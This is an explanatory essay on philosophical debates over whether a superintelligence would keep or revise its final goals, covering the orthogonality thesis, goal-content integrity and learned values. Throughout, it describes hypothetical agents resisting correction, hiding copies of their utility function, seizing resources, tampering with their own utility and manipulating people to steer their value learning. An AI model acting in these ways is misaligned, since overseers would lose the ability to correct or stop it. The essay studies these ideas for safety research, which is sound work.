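# Would a superintelligence revise its final goals on reflection? The philosophical arguments

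## The view under challenge: any goal can go with any intelligence, and agents protect their goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Whether such a machine would keep its original goal or reconsider it and perhaps adopt a better one affects how dangerous it would be, since a machine that began with a harmful goal might eventually reject it. The arguments in this debate respond to a pessimistic view that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed between 2003 and 2014. On this view, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and an intelligent agent will normally protect whatever goal it has.

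Bostrom's earlier definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), requires a superintelligence to outdo the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one game. The definition does not depend on the hardware, and the 2014 version also leaves open whether the machine would be conscious.

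### Goals and utility functions

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. The standard example, which Bostrom used in 2003, is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would want steel and electricity only as means, and would lose interest in steel if it found a way to make paperclips without it. It would use matter to make paperclips without bearing humans any ill will. Bostrom imagined it turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

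In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) added the examples of a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi forever. He chose odd goals on purpose, to show that an artificial mind need not care about the things animals care about. Evolution gave animals an interest in food, safety and offspring, and a social species may also care about reputation. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with one of these simple goals than one with human-like values.

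A utility function puts a goal into numbers. It is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how much the agent values it, and for the paperclip maximizer the number could just be the count of paperclips. An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

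EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action *a*, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. An even chance of 1,000 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 500, so the maximizer would prefer a guaranteed 600. The probabilities express the agent's beliefs, and the utilities express its preferences. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. In a talk, Omohundro (2007, *The Basic AI Drives*) called this separation of beliefs and preferences fundamental.

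Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would drift towards this model whatever its original design. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources without gaining anything it values. For example, a system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and burn fuel. A machine that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such faults. Bostrom was more cautious about a related argument concerning beliefs, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs and may save itself effort.

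### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. The 2014 book repeats the thesis, and *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's summary of the passage, lists much the same qualifications as the 2012 paper.

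The words "in principle" make this a thesis about logical possibility. Bostrom noted that even engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence might find it very hard to give it a chosen goal. The thesis also doesn't imply anything about how probable a paperclip maximizer is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people slide from the modest claim of possibility to an inflated estimate of the chance of hostile AI. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

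The case for the thesis starts from Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, just as the same route planner can guide a driver to a hospital or a casino.

The thesis depends heavily on defining intelligence as instrumental skill. Bostrom illustrated this with a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man might still be a superb planner and so highly intelligent in the instrumental sense. Bostrom treated morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts that any fully rational agent would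 grasp and act on, a machine could lack the faculty this takes and still be very powerful. This is a fair reason to study instrumental skill if the aim is to predict what machines will do. But the thesis then covers only that kind of skill, whereas the 2003 definition of superintelligence had included general wisdom.

### Hume's view, and why the thesis does not depend on it

The thesis resembles the view of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume that reason alone does not set goals. According to Hume, a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire as well. Suppose the paperclip maximizer learns that its factories are causing a famine. On Hume's view, that belief will change its conduct only if it already wants people to live, or if famine slows production. Even the belief that causing famines is wrong would not move it unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong.

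If Hume was right, one objection to orthogonality fails at its first premise. The philosopher John Danaher calls it the motivating belief objection, in a passage that *Superintelligence 9* reprints. According to this objection, some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, so a sufficiently intelligent agent must have certain goals and cannot have certain others. If moral realism is also true, meaning that there are objective moral truths, the goals it must have may well be moral ones.

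Bostrom described three ways orthogonality could still hold if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent but never acquire the motivating beliefs at all. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Danaher expected a committed moral realist to reject the appeal to overriding desires and say that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override desires. He found the point about missing beliefs harder to defeat, since an agent can be good at getting what it wants without having true beliefs on every subject. One commenter in the reading group called Bostrom's distinction between his view and Hume's hair-splitting, because if motivating beliefs exist but desires always override them, Hume was close enough to the truth. That seems fair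 for overriding desires but less convincing for missing beliefs, because an agent that would be moved by a moral belief if it had one is merely ignorant, unlike the kind of agent Hume described.

### Goal-content integrity

Whether an agent will keep its goal once it has one is a separate question. Bostrom took it up in 2003, with the aim of reassuring readers. He argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness, just as someone who tries to turn himself into a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Omohundro made the idea more general and more worrying. *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, describes "drives" that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something in the design counteracts them. In almost all systems, one of these drives is to protect the utility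 function from modification. Bostrom's 2012 paper calls this goal-content integrity and lists it among the instrumental goals that help with almost any final goal.

The argument has three steps.

1. The agent judges its options by its present goal, and this includes the option of changing that goal.
2. A future self with a different goal would serve the present goal less well.
3. So the agent has a reason, now, to prevent the change.

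Suppose the paperclip maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and only a thousand if it turns itself into a staple maximizer, which would go on to make a billion staples. The second future rates very highly under the new utility function, but the agent chooses using its current one, under which the change loses nearly a billion paperclips. Omohundro's own example was a person wondering whether to try crack cocaine, who can foresee that she might be blissful as an addict but refuses because that life looks terrible to her now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Omohundro expected machines to take precautions against such changes to their goals. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) mentions copying the utility function and locking the copies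 away in safe places.

The agent's reason for protecting its final goal is purely instrumental, so it need not be fond of the goal or want to stay the same. This reason does not extend to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns of better means. Machines meant to learn their values face the same difficulty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, pointed out that an agent that updates its values while at work has ample opportunity to steer the updates in favour of the values it already holds.

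Both Omohundro and Bostrom allowed exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, so that changing it is the best way to satisfy it. If a rarely used part of the function takes up a lot of storage, the agent may gain by deleting it. An agent might also make itself value revenge, and let others see this, to deter attacks, or adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. Bostrom added the case of an agent that already wants to become, say, compassionate. In all these cases the agent changes its goal because the change serves what it wants now, not because it has concluded that the goal was bad.

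People look like a counterexample, since they often let their values drift. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love the child later for its own sake. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that the argument need not hold for humans, whose competing drives may leave them with no single top goal. It holds for an agent with a definite goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal. This leaves open whether a superintelligence would have such a structure. Omohundro thinks it would, mainly because of the expected-utility theorem.

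### Two theses in one argument

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, while goal-content integrity is about how an agent's goals develop over time. Stuart Armstrong defends orthogonality in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but he explicitly tries to show only that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, not that goals and intelligence vary freely "in any dynamical sense". Paperclip maximizers could be possible even if each of them would abandon paperclips after a week's thought. Equally, agents might protect their goals even if only kind goals could go with high intelligence.

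The usual argument for catastrophe needs both orthogonality and goal-content integrity. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Goal-content integrity is not one of the premises, but Müller and Cannon say that orthogonality crucially requires the objectives to stay stable however intelligent the system becomes. It is clearer to count that stability as a separate assumption. Orthogonality allows that someone might build a superintelligence with a harmful goal, and goal-content integrity is the reason to expect that the machine would keep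 the goal and resist anyone who tried to correct it. In Bostrom's account, a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself and its goal system. Without goal-content integrity, the danger might pass once the machine had thought about what it was doing, though it could do a great deal of harm before then.

### Four claims about revising a goal

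The statement that a superintelligence might revise its goals can mean any of four things:

1. An agent *could* revise its final goal.
2. It *may* do so without irrationality.
3. It *would* do so.
4. The new goal would be a *moral* one.

Hardly anyone denies that an agent could revise its final goals. A paperclip maximizer with access to its own code is able to overwrite its goal, and Omohundro expected machines to guard their utility functions because such changes are possible. Whether an agent can make such a change without being irrational depends on the standards of reason, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that deliberately changing one's top goal is generally irrational. The claim that an agent would revise its goals is a prediction. A change can be rational and never happen, just as it may be reasonable for a person to take up the violin even if they never do. A change can also result from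 a fault, without any reasoning. Nor does revising a final goal necessarily make anyone safer, since a maximizer could simply switch from paperclips to staples.

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence that had to learn a complex final goal would have to reason about it, and would probably become ethical in the process. Armstrong argues against presuming that a machine's goals are moral because it is highly intelligent. Müller and Cannon argue chiefly that an agent could revise its goals if its intelligence were general enough to threaten humanity.

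## Whether a rational agent must keep its final goal

Armstrong published a detailed defence of the orthogonality thesis in 2013. Most of it concerns which agents are possible, but at one point it relies on goal-content integrity, the idea that an agent will protect its final goal. In 2025 three philosophers argued that an agent can drop its final goal without being irrational.

### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

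Armstrong began by admitting that the thesis is not literally true, and he turned Bostrom's exceptions into two explicit exclusions. The first covers goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as impressing people who would like the agent to be less efficient. The second covers goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean efficiency in achieving goals across varied situations, which is close to Bostrom's instrumental skill.

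Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, so anyone who can measure a goal can turn it into a reward signal and describe an ideally effective agent for that goal. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined giving an AIXI-like agent with some goal G the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself could not exist.

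This assumes that the designer would succeed. Someone who thinks that no efficient machine could have goal G will say that even AIXI would fail. Armstrong replied that this person must also believe that a human society with strong incentives, huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine. For a goal like making paperclips, these claims are very hard to believe.

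Armstrong made a weaker claim about machines that people might actually build, namely that high intelligence would put very little constraint on their goals. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person would share that person's goals. He also suggested ways to extend this range. People with a gun to their heads will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A programmer could build a similar threat into a machine by adding a simple subroutine that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes the rest of the system when there is none. G would be only an instrumental goal for the threatened part, but the machine as a whole would pursue it.

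Armstrong's argument about superintelligent machines uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect it to a human-level machine with goal G. The machine asks the Oracle what each action would lead to and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who denies that one is possible must also deny that engineers could build an Oracle and use it this way. Armstrong found that implausible, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if that skill vanished whenever the goal changed. An opponent could answer that an Oracle would have its own goals and might refuse to help with a harmful plan, but would then have to argue that a machine good at prediction must care what people do with its predictions.

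### The case against convergence

People who expect a superintelligence to become moral usually believe that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, a claim Armstrong called convergence. Orthogonality would also be false if a weaker claim were true, which he called incompleteness: that there are large classes of goals no such machine could have. Armstrong thought incompleteness was easier to believe than convergence.

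Armstrong argued against convergence by imagining a builder, human or machine, that has goal G and can make a superintelligence. The builder will achieve less of G if the new machine has a different goal, so it will do everything it can to pass G on. If convergence is true, the builder must fail even if it knows about the danger and tries to prevent it. A machine that improves itself in steps must also fail to keep G, however carefully it proceeds. Armstrong thought this very unlikely. He added that if machines don't end up with the goals their builders intended, accidents and faulty programming might just as well give them a wider range of goals.

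The argument depends on the assumption that agents try to preserve their goals, for which Armstrong cited Omohundro. A builder that didn't care what its successor wanted would take no precautions.

Armstrong deliberately set moral realism aside because philosophers disagree about what it means and he saw no empirical way to settle their disputes. He thought the range of goals that people could program was, by contrast, a mainly empirical question. This leaves a large gap in his argument, because someone who thinks that reason can discover moral truths, and that these truths motivate whoever discovers them, will expect the convergence that Armstrong found implausible. He also did not argue that machines with dangerous goals are likely. A real team would aim at a narrow range of goals, and for them his thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not make a machine's goals good.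 Some people assume that a clever machine will work out the right morality, and Armstrong wrote in an earlier draft that the paper would succeed if it forced them to give positive arguments.

### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler challenged goal-content integrity without appealing to morality. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, superintelligences with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. Southan, Ward and Semler think protecting one's final goal is not one of them.

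Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to the ends one has) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). An ends-rational agent could find a reason to change its goal. Bostrom and Omohundro don't assume that a superintelligence would be ends-rational, so Southan, Ward and Semler don't either. They argue that even a purely means-rational agent may drop its final goal.

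In a slightly simplified version of one of Southan, Ward and Semler's examples, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal before the second, and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this and doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day but not on the second, when she no longer has the goal. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has. They call this the timing problem because there is no time at which her means-rationality fails.

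The obvious objection is that Marian is irrational on the first day, because she lets herself lose the goal while she still wants the wall to be blue. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening, she would wake up wanting to paint and be unable to. But they make an exception when the means she loses is the goal itself. In that case she wakes up without wanting to paint, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

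Critics objected to this argument online, saying that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, and that an agent can neglect them whether or not it later fails. A driver who ignores an empty fuel tank is irrational when she sets off, even if a passing motorist rescues her. When Marian decides not to press the button, she wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it. On this view she is irrational at that moment, whatever she wants the next day.

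The critics seem to be right about Marian, though the answer may differ for an agent that gives up its goal at once. Some philosophers hold a "wide-scope" view of instrumental rationality, which forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. So Marian could avoid irrationality by giving up her goal at the moment she decides not to press the button. But in the example she keeps the goal for the rest of the day, and so remains in the forbidden state for that time. The wide-scope view is also disputed, partly because the three escapes don't seem equally rational. Giving up a belief merely to escape the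 conflict looks worse than giving up the end.

An agent may also be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, an idea of the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's that Andreou (2023) discusses. A person who wants to write a book might have a decent excuse for each day she puts it off, and still be irrational for never writing it. But she wants to write the book the whole time, whereas Marian's goal disappears. The comparison therefore shows that checking one moment at a time may not be enough, but it doesn't prove that Marian is irrational.

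Even if the timing argument succeeds, it shows only that reason permits a change of goal. Southan, Ward and Semler do not predict that a superintelligence would change its goal, and in discussion Southan accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Whether a superintelligence would keep its goal may depend more on how useful that is than on whether reason requires it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown, and finds that instrumental rationality would bias Sia towards preserving its desires even if they were chosen at random.

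The timing argument applies only to an agent that changes its own goal, such as a machine that rewrites itself to become more intelligent, so it also leaves much of Armstrong's case against convergence intact. If a builder makes a separate machine and the machine goes wrong, the builder fails at goal G while still holding it. Means-rationality therefore gives the builder good reason to be careful.

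### Two ways of scoring the future

Much of the dispute depends on how an agent scores a future in which its goal has changed. It could score the whole future by the goal it has today, or score each part of the future by the goal it will hold at that time. In symbols:

Today's goal: E[Σ V_t0(s_t)]

The goal held at each moment: E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, V_t0 is the value of that state under today's goal, and V_t is its value under the goal the agent has at time *t*. The sum runs over all times, and E is the expected value.

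Suppose a machine can either make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or switch overnight to the goal of making cakes and make 12 cakes on the second day.

| | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to cakes overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Score by today's goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Score by the goal held at each moment | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 12 = 22 |

A machine that scores by today's goal will keep making paperclips, while a machine that scores each moment by the goal it holds then will switch to cakes. The score of 22 for switching depends on counting a cake under the cake goal as equal to a paperclip under the paperclip goal. If each cake counted for only 0.8, switching would score 19.6, and the second machine would also stay with paperclips. Neither goal determines this exchange rate, which is one reason to find this way of scoring strange.

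Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved what follows from such rules. In their model, an agent's action at each step consists of something it does in the world and a choice of the utility function it will have next. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

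They call an agent hedonistic if it scores each step by the utility function in force after that step. Such an agent does best by adopting a function that gives everything the value 1, which earns it the highest possible score, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Their example is a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its utility permanently to 1. After that, it has no reason to win at chess. In the worst case, its only aim would be to survive and keep receiving that utility, and people might find it hard to stop.

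The paperclip machine would also switch under this rule, provided the overnight change counts as a separate step. If the machine changed its goal as part of the first day's work, that day's paperclips would score zero under the cake goal, and the total would be only 12. But a hedonistic agent could do better than the cake goal by choosing a goal that any outcome would satisfy.

An agent that judges outcomes by its current goal also needs foresight to protect that goal. Everitt and colleagues describe an "ignorant" agent that uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect its behaviour. It would expect 20 paperclips either way, so it would be indifferent to the switch and might make it by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts how its altered self would behave. They proved that an optimal realistic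 agent will make only changes to itself that are harmless by its original utility function. A realistic chess program would predict that its future self would play badly with its utility fixed at 1, so it would leave the function alone.

Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for agents that have foresight and score the future by their current goal. Greater intelligence might well bring foresight, but it does not obviously make an agent score the future that way. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. An agent that makes small mistakes each time it rewrites itself could drift far from its original goal.

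One critic suggested that the timing argument simply describes hedonistic agents. Southan disagreed, because the argument does not depend on an agent gaining anything by changing its goal. In an example from the discussion, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and refuses cake on Tuesday. The critic counted this as a failure because her goal on Monday was to eat the cake, but Southan did not, because she no longer had that goal on Tuesday. If Ronya cares only about avoiding failure at goals she still has, she has no reason either to keep the goal or to drop it.

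The remaining dispute is over what it means to have a goal. The paperclip maximizer of the standard argument wants more paperclips to exist, whether or not it will still want them tomorrow. An agent that minds failure only while it holds the goal wants something else, roughly to make paperclips for as long as it feels like it. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and thinks an agent could pursue something for its own sake without being attached to it in the way people often are. That may be true of some agents, but one that uses its present utility function to maximize expected utility over the whole future must reject any change of goal that would lower that utility. It can't treat keeping its goal as useful but optional, so the timing argument has little force against it.

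Another commenter thought engineers were likely to build agents of this kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making a very useful AI that isn't like that. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on an assumption about how people will build machines. Bostrom and Omohundro had wanted a conclusion about almost any superintelligence, however alien.

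### When changing the goal serves the goal

An agent that judges outcomes by its current goal will sometimes have a good reason to give that goal up. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) imagined a more powerful machine kidnapping a paperclip maximizer and ordering it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will make and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer cannot fake obedience, because the kidnapper can read its source code. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal without deciding that ecosystems matter more than paperclips.

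Häggström notes that the maximizer would obey under both classical theories of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It seems it would not obey under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory intended partly to protect agents from this sort of blackmail. Threatening an agent is less useful if it is known never to give in. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström, collects many similar cases in which dealings with other agents lead a superintelligence to rewrite its goal.

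### How many goals would be stable?

Häggström also reports Armstrong's suggestion to picture every possible goal as a point in a space, and an agent's changes of goal as a path through it. Some points may be stable, meaning that an agent that reaches one keeps that goal. Orthogonality suggests that most goals are stable. If there is one true morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, only the goal it prescribes is stable. The number of stable goals could also fall between these extremes, or be zero, in which case the agent would never settle on a goal.

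Armstrong's restricted thesis is only that agents with almost any goal can exist, so it does not settle how many goals are stable. Except in cases like the ultimatum, most goals will be stable if agents foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge the future by their current goal. For hedonistic agents, the stable goals would be those that any outcome satisfies. If there were only a few stable goals, but more than one, designers could not give a superintelligence just any lasting goal, but its initial goal would still matter. Häggström concluded that designers would then have to find out which stable goals lead to good outcomes, and start the machine with a goal from which it would move towards one of them.

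## Petersen's argument that learning a goal leads to ethics

The arguments so far suppose that a superintelligence already has a definite final goal, which it then keeps or gives up. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, which appeared in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* in 2017, Petersen starts instead from a machine whose final goal is still incomplete. He was playing devil's advocate against Bostrom's book, and he relied as far as possible on things Bostrom had already accepted. He takes five premises from Bostrom:

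1. Most final goals are underspecified when a programmer first states them.
2. A machine has to learn the rest of such a goal.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is coherence reasoning, which means adjusting beliefs and goals to fit one another, with none of them exempt from revision.
4. A coherent agent's plans must fit the final goals it will have later.
5. They must also fit the goals of its successors, meaning its future selves, copies and descendants.

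The other two are his own:

6. Coherence also extends backwards, to the goals of the agent's predecessors. These include its human designers and, through them, everyone else.
7. Seeking coherence among everyone's goals is ethical reasoning.

Petersen concludes that a superintelligence that has to learn a complex goal will be ethical.

### Goals that a programmer cannot finish

Telling a machine to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open what counts as a paperclip. Petersen asks whether the goal covers staples, C-clamps, clips only 20 nanometres long that could not hold paper, clips so flimsy that they would snap in use, or clips that exist only in a computer simulation. It is also unclear whether ordinary clips would count if they had no possible use because the machine had turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. This case matters for safety, since a machine that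 counted only usable clips would be much less of a threat. Showing the machine a sample doesn't help much, because it would still need to know whether to copy the sample's shape, its history or the dust on it. Bostrom had made a similar point about happiness, which a programmer would have to define in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses.

Petersen infers that the machine must learn what its goal is. But the machine may have nothing to learn, even if its programmers failed to specify fully what they wanted. If the program counts paperclips with a crude test, a staple simply passes or fails. Some of Bostrom's examples are similar. A superintelligence with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into smiles, because that satisfies the goal its programmers actually gave it. Petersen's claim is therefore most plausible for machines whose designers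 deliberately leave the goal open and give them a way to learn the rest.

### Hume's dilemma and coherence

A machine can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves a further goal. A paperclip maximizer may take up mining, for example, and continue only if the ore helps it make clips. A final goal has no further goal to check it against, which leads to a problem Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some other standard, and that standard was the real final goal all along. If the machine has no reason, the change is arbitrary and isn't learning. Either way, it seems that nothing can learn a final goal.

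People appear to reason about their final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer above money, and readers think he has improved and not merely changed. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better means to it, that goal gives him very little guidance, and deciding what happiness consists in is hard to separate from deciding how to get it. Petersen borrows from specificationism, the view in ethics that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more precise. His standard for a good specification is overall coherence, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

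*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) uses wedding seating as a simple example of coherence reasoning. The planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on, then looks for the seating with the highest total. A machine would instead have to fit together its beliefs and desires. If a goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, one of those clauses must be dropped. A belief that some material doesn't exist rules out the goal of making clips from it. Goals also affect beliefs, since a machine that wants strong, light clips has a reason to study materials.

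These examples show how a machine could repair a contradictory or impossible goal, but not that coherence would single out one specification as the best. Counting every clip and counting only usable clips can each fit with everything the machine believes. To choose between them, it needs something more, such as evidence of what its makers wanted, and a reason to care about that evidence.

### Learning a goal against a fixed standard

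Petersen's model for such learning is a system that Bostrom adapted from a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's idea, which LessWrong's *value learning* quotes, was to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, instead of a single utility function. The agent rates a possible world *w* like this:

Û(w) = Σ U_i(w) P(ν(U_i) | w)

Here U_i is one of the candidate utility functions, and U_i(*w*) is the value it gives to world *w*. ν is a "value criterion", the standard that a utility function must meet to be the correct one. P(ν(U_i) | *w*) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that U_i is correct if the world is *w*. As with expected utility, the agent weights each value by its probability and adds up the results.

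Suppose U1 counts any clip and U2 counts only usable ones, each on its own scale from 0 to 100. World A, which is full of tiny clips, scores 100 under U1 and 0 under U2. World B has far fewer clips, but people can use them, so it scores 10 under U1 and 100 under U2. For simplicity, the agent's credences are the same in both worlds.

| Credence in U1 and in U2 | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60 + 0 = 60 | 6 + 40 = 46 |
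| 0.4 and 0.6 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 4 + 60 = 64 |

The agent prefers world A if its credence in U1 is above about 0.53, and world B if it is below. A few conversations with people who use paperclips might reverse its plans without changing ν.

Bostrom therefore denied that such an agent revises its goal. "Learning does not change the goal," he wrote; it changes only the agent's beliefs about the goal. In one of his examples, the agent's goal is to realize as fully as possible the values he has described in an envelope. The agent's guesses about those values might change every day, but its goal of realizing them would not.

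This makes the system a poor model for the coherence reasoning Petersen needs, in which nothing is exempt from revision. The agent never revises ν, and what it learns about its goal depends on ν. If the criterion is what its makers meant by a paperclip, the agent will probably move towards usable clips. It will move towards tiny ones if the criterion is whatever definition allows the most clips to exist, and further learning will only make it more certain. Petersen acknowledged that it was a mystery how anyone could specify a detailed criterion and keep it under control.

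A badly chosen criterion could also give the agent a reason to interfere with its own learning. Suppose ν is whatever people want from their paperclips, and that bringing about world A would involve persuading people to want tiny ones. The agent's credence in U1, given world A, might then be 0.9, so world A would score 90 and beat world B's 64. In his 2020 paper, Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the agent adjusts what it values to suit the world it can easily have.

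### Consistency over time

Christine Korsgaard and other philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant think that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting thereby becomes ethical. Petersen didn't rely on this view because Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, had objected that it seems possible for a Caligula to want as much suffering in the world as he can get and still have fully coherent beliefs and plans. Petersen argued that a superintelligence would also hold certain unusual beliefs about itself, and that these beliefs together with coherence would be enough to make it ethical.

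Petersen begins with Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, but minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such an agent Hortense and works out how she would have to live. Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to prevent this in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the appointment. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concludes that Hortense in effect changes her final goal twice a week. That makes her instrumentally irrational by Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity, although Bostrom had said that Parfit's man might be a superb instrumental reasoner.

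A different version of the example shows that consistency over time rules out few goals. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, describes a man whose preferences are the same all week. He discounts pain on Tuesdays just because of the day, even though it would feel as bad as on any other, and he would choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over moderate suffering on a Wednesday. Chappell finds this no less irrational. Since the man's goals don't conflict over time, as Hortense's do, the fault must lie in what he wants. A paperclip maximizer also wants the same thing every day, and consistency over time would hold it to that goal, as it would hold any agent to its goal, good or bad.

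### From successors back to makers

A computer program can copy itself or swap memories with another program, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent. Bostrom thought a population of such programs might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of individuals, and that it might make more sense to group them by their values, into what he called teleological threads. Petersen infers that a paperclip maximizer would see no real difference between reaching its goal through its own future self and through a descendant.

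He thought this went a long way towards ethics, because a central difficulty in ethics is seeing other people as on a par with oneself. Thomas Nagel and Parfit had both tried to extend concern for one's own future to concern for others. The usual objection is that a person who sacrifices for her future self gets the benefit later, unlike a person who sacrifices for a stranger. This objection depends on a clear line between people, which copying minds would blur.

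But a blurred line between oneself and others only challenges self-interest, and the paperclip maximizer isn't selfish. Its goal is for paperclips to exist, whoever makes them. Even after learning that the line is blurred, it will treat a copy of itself that has switched to staples as an obstacle. In Bostrom's account, agents belong to the same thread because they share a goal, so belonging to a thread gives an agent no reason to care about agents with other goals.

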